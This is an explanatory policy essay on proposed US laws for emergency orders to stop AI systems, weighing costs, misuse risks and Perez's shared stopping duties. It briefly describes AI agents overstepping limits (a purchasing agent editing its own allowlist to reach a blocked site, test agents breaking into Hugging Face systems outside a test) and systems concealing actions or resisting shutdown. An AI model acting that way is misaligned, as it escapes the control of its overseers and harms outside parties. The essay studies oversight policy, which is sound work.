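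Disobeying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day. For a company that earns $500 million a year from the system, just enough to qualify, that is almost 15 times its daily revenue from the system. For one that earns $50 billion a year, it is about 15 percent of that daily revenue, so a very large company could afford to disobey while it argued its case.

The triggers differ in how much harm they require. At the illustrative rate of $100,000 an hour, the purchasing agent would have to misbehave around the clock for nearly six weeks to cause $100 million in damage. But the fourth trigger requires no minimum damage. If the agent edited its own allowlist to reach a blocked website, that might count as changing a safety restriction, even if no money moved. An official could use such a broad definition against almost any developer whose agents had broken a rule once.

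The bill's exemption for testing may be too broad. OpenAI's agents were under test in July when they broke into Hugging Face, whose systems were not part of the test. It is unclear whether the bill would cover that intrusion. The draft is dated eight days before OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, which may explain why it doesn't address agents that reach systems outside a test.

The June withdrawal probably would not have met the bill's conditions, because a person demonstrating a jailbreak isn't one of the four triggers. But the bill leaves export controls in place, so the government could do the same again.

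Perez points out that the emergency power responds to incidents that have already happened, not to imminent harm. An order could still come before any damage, because the incident could be a system concealing its actions or resisting a shutdown. Two other objections seem more serious. The first is that an order has no time limit and the bill sets no conditions for resuming service. The second is that an order applies only to the company that operates the model. In the purchasing example, an order could stop the provider's model, but it wouldn't apply to the deployer, the bank or the firm that runs the document checker.

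### Other bills, and a veto in California

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed a simpler rule, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require anyone who sells an advanced model in the United States to give it a kill switch, but the company would decide when to use it. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to fast-track the bill, but that requires every senator's consent, and his fellow Republican Rand Paul objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He suggested that a bipartisan committee study the risks first, but Kennedy rejected this as another delay.

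ITPro lists two more September proposals. The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on 15 September, would have NIST develop guidelines for controlling agents. Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced the AI Emergency Button Act in the House on 24 September. ITPro expected that any bill could take months to become law, and in early October Perez still found no federal law on stopping AI.

Two years earlier, California's legislature passed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" covering training, the model and every derivative under the developer's control. In some circumstances, operators of large computing clusters would have needed the same ability. Developers would have had to describe in advance the conditions for a shutdown and take into account the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The governor vetoed the bill on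 29 September 2024.

### Arguments for and against public authority

A company deciding whether to stop its own AI system may bear only a small part of the harm the system causes. Suppose the purchasing agent's $100,000 an hour of harm fell entirely on suppliers. Suspending the agent would still cost the company $3,000 an hour, so the company would have no financial reason to suspend it, even if it were certain that the agent was misbehaving. Lawsuits and damage to its reputation would give it somewhat more reason to act, but only slowly. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test and had no control over OpenAI's agents, so someone else needs to be able to act for people in that position.

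The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models commits companies to withdraw a model if its systemic risks are unacceptable, but each company decides what is acceptable. Perez notes that the developer usually knows the most about a model but also has legal, financial and reputational interests in keeping it running. Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act want the government to be able to overrule the developer in serious cases. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation calls the bill a "commonsense safeguard" in *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*.

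Speed is only sometimes an argument for government orders. The June letter took effect within hours, faster than most lawsuits could have. But Hugging Face had to stop the July intrusion by itself, and officials would not have known which company to send an order to until OpenAI traced the source four days later. An order is useful when the source is known and its owner is unwilling or slow to act, but those under attack still need their own defences.

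Critics of public authority worry about political misuse, and the June episode gives them some evidence. Axios notes that the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic for government use when the Commerce Department restricted its models abroad. Officials gave a security reason for the order, and the earlier blacklisting doesn't show that it was a punishment. But the government didn't publish the order or have other agencies review it, so outsiders couldn't rule out a worse motive. Future officials could use the same secrecy against a company they disliked.

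Officials may also act on weak evidence. Anthropic maintained that it had received only a verbal account of a narrow jailbreak before losing two products. Regulators depend heavily on what developers tell them or, as in this case, on what a rival company claims. A government with its own capable testers would be less likely to stop a safe system or leave a dangerous one running.

The third objection concerns services that depend on the model. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro that a shutdown could cause economic harm if officials trigger it "too aggressively or without clear standards". Suppose 1,000 companies each run an agent like the purchasing agent on the same model, and withdrawing the model costs them $3 million an hour in total. If one agent is faulty, the withdrawal prevents at most $100,000 of harm an hour. If the fault lies in the model and affects all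 1,000 agents, withdrawing it could prevent up to $100 million an hour. At the maximum harm per agent, the break-even point is 30 faulty agents. An official therefore needs to know whether the fault lies in one deployment or in the model, and should be able to order the suspension of a single account.

Officials would be unable to stop some copies of an AI system, whatever the law allowed. Charlotte Wilson of Check Point told ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and networks everywhere, and that "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down". FindLaw compares the AI Kill Switch Act to closing the barn door before all the horses escape. An order to a provider does little about a model that thousands of people have downloaded. If the law allowed it, officials could still order a cloud company to stop renting servers to one dangerous user.

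On balance, the case for some public power is good, since Anthropic accepted the principle even while under an order it thought mistaken. Published reasons, a clear trigger and quick independent review would answer much of the worry about misuse and evidence. The June order had none of these, as far as the public record shows. Better procedure wouldn't stop downloaded copies, so a stopping law can't be a government's only defence against a dangerous model.

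### Stopping duties at several sites

Under Perez's proposal, everyone who controls part of an agent's activity would share the duty to stop it. Each would have to maintain a way to halt its part and use it when ordered. Before deployment, the firms involved would agree on a binding plan for interrupting the agent together. A supervising agency could also send emergency orders to companies the agent relies on, such as those that rent out computing power, host models or carry the agent's requests to its tools.

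Such an order would have to name the activity, give reasons and limit disruption to other users. It would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary. It would also state the conditions for resuming and who may certify that they have been met. The affected companies would get a prompt review. If these rules had applied in June, the Commerce Department would have had to explain its evidence and seek a renewal, instead of leaving the order in force "until further notice".

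Perez cites Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in November 2008, in support of binding duties. Antivirus companies, domain registries and internet providers worked together to contain it, but only as volunteers. One participant recalled that the group couldn't force its members to do anything because they would have left. Stopping an AI agent might require as many companies to cooperate, and some of them would lose money by helping.

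Adding controls also creates opportunities for abuse. A criminal who could imitate an agency's orders could shut down a competitor's service, so Perez would have each company verify who sent an order and whether the sender had the authority to issue it. Complying would also cost money, and a small firm like the operator of the document checker might struggle to keep someone on call for an order that may never come. The law could reasonably require less of such firms.

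The agency would need evidence from someone other than the developer. Banks and hospitals often notice an AI system's failures before its provider does, but European law requires them to report a serious incident to the provider first and the authority afterwards. Perez proposes that they inform both at once, see the provider's test records, and receive a reasoned decision from the authority within a fixed time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies and giving them the right to publish their findings, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this. This could improve the evidence, but it is voluntary, and the evaluators would have no power to order a system stopped.

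Other alternatives leave the decision with companies. Kennedy's bill would guarantee that a switch exists, and NIST guidelines could make switches work better, without giving officials a power they could misuse. Both would help a company that wants to stop its system and can't, but they wouldn't help outsiders if the company preferred to keep the system running. If chips needed a renewable licence, the developer would need permission to continue, and whoever renews the licences would have more power than any of the bills would give.

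Perez also plans for stops that fail or come too late. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to keep a minimum service going without AI, and the law would delay some actions from becoming final so that people could still intervene. A bank might have to hold certain transfers before settling them, for example. With a one-hour hold, the purchasing company could still recover up to 36 payments, worth $90,000, after stopping the agent. Most of its suppliers wouldn't notice waiting an extra hour for their money. Perez would exempt actions that are dangerous to delay, such as an urgent order for medicine.
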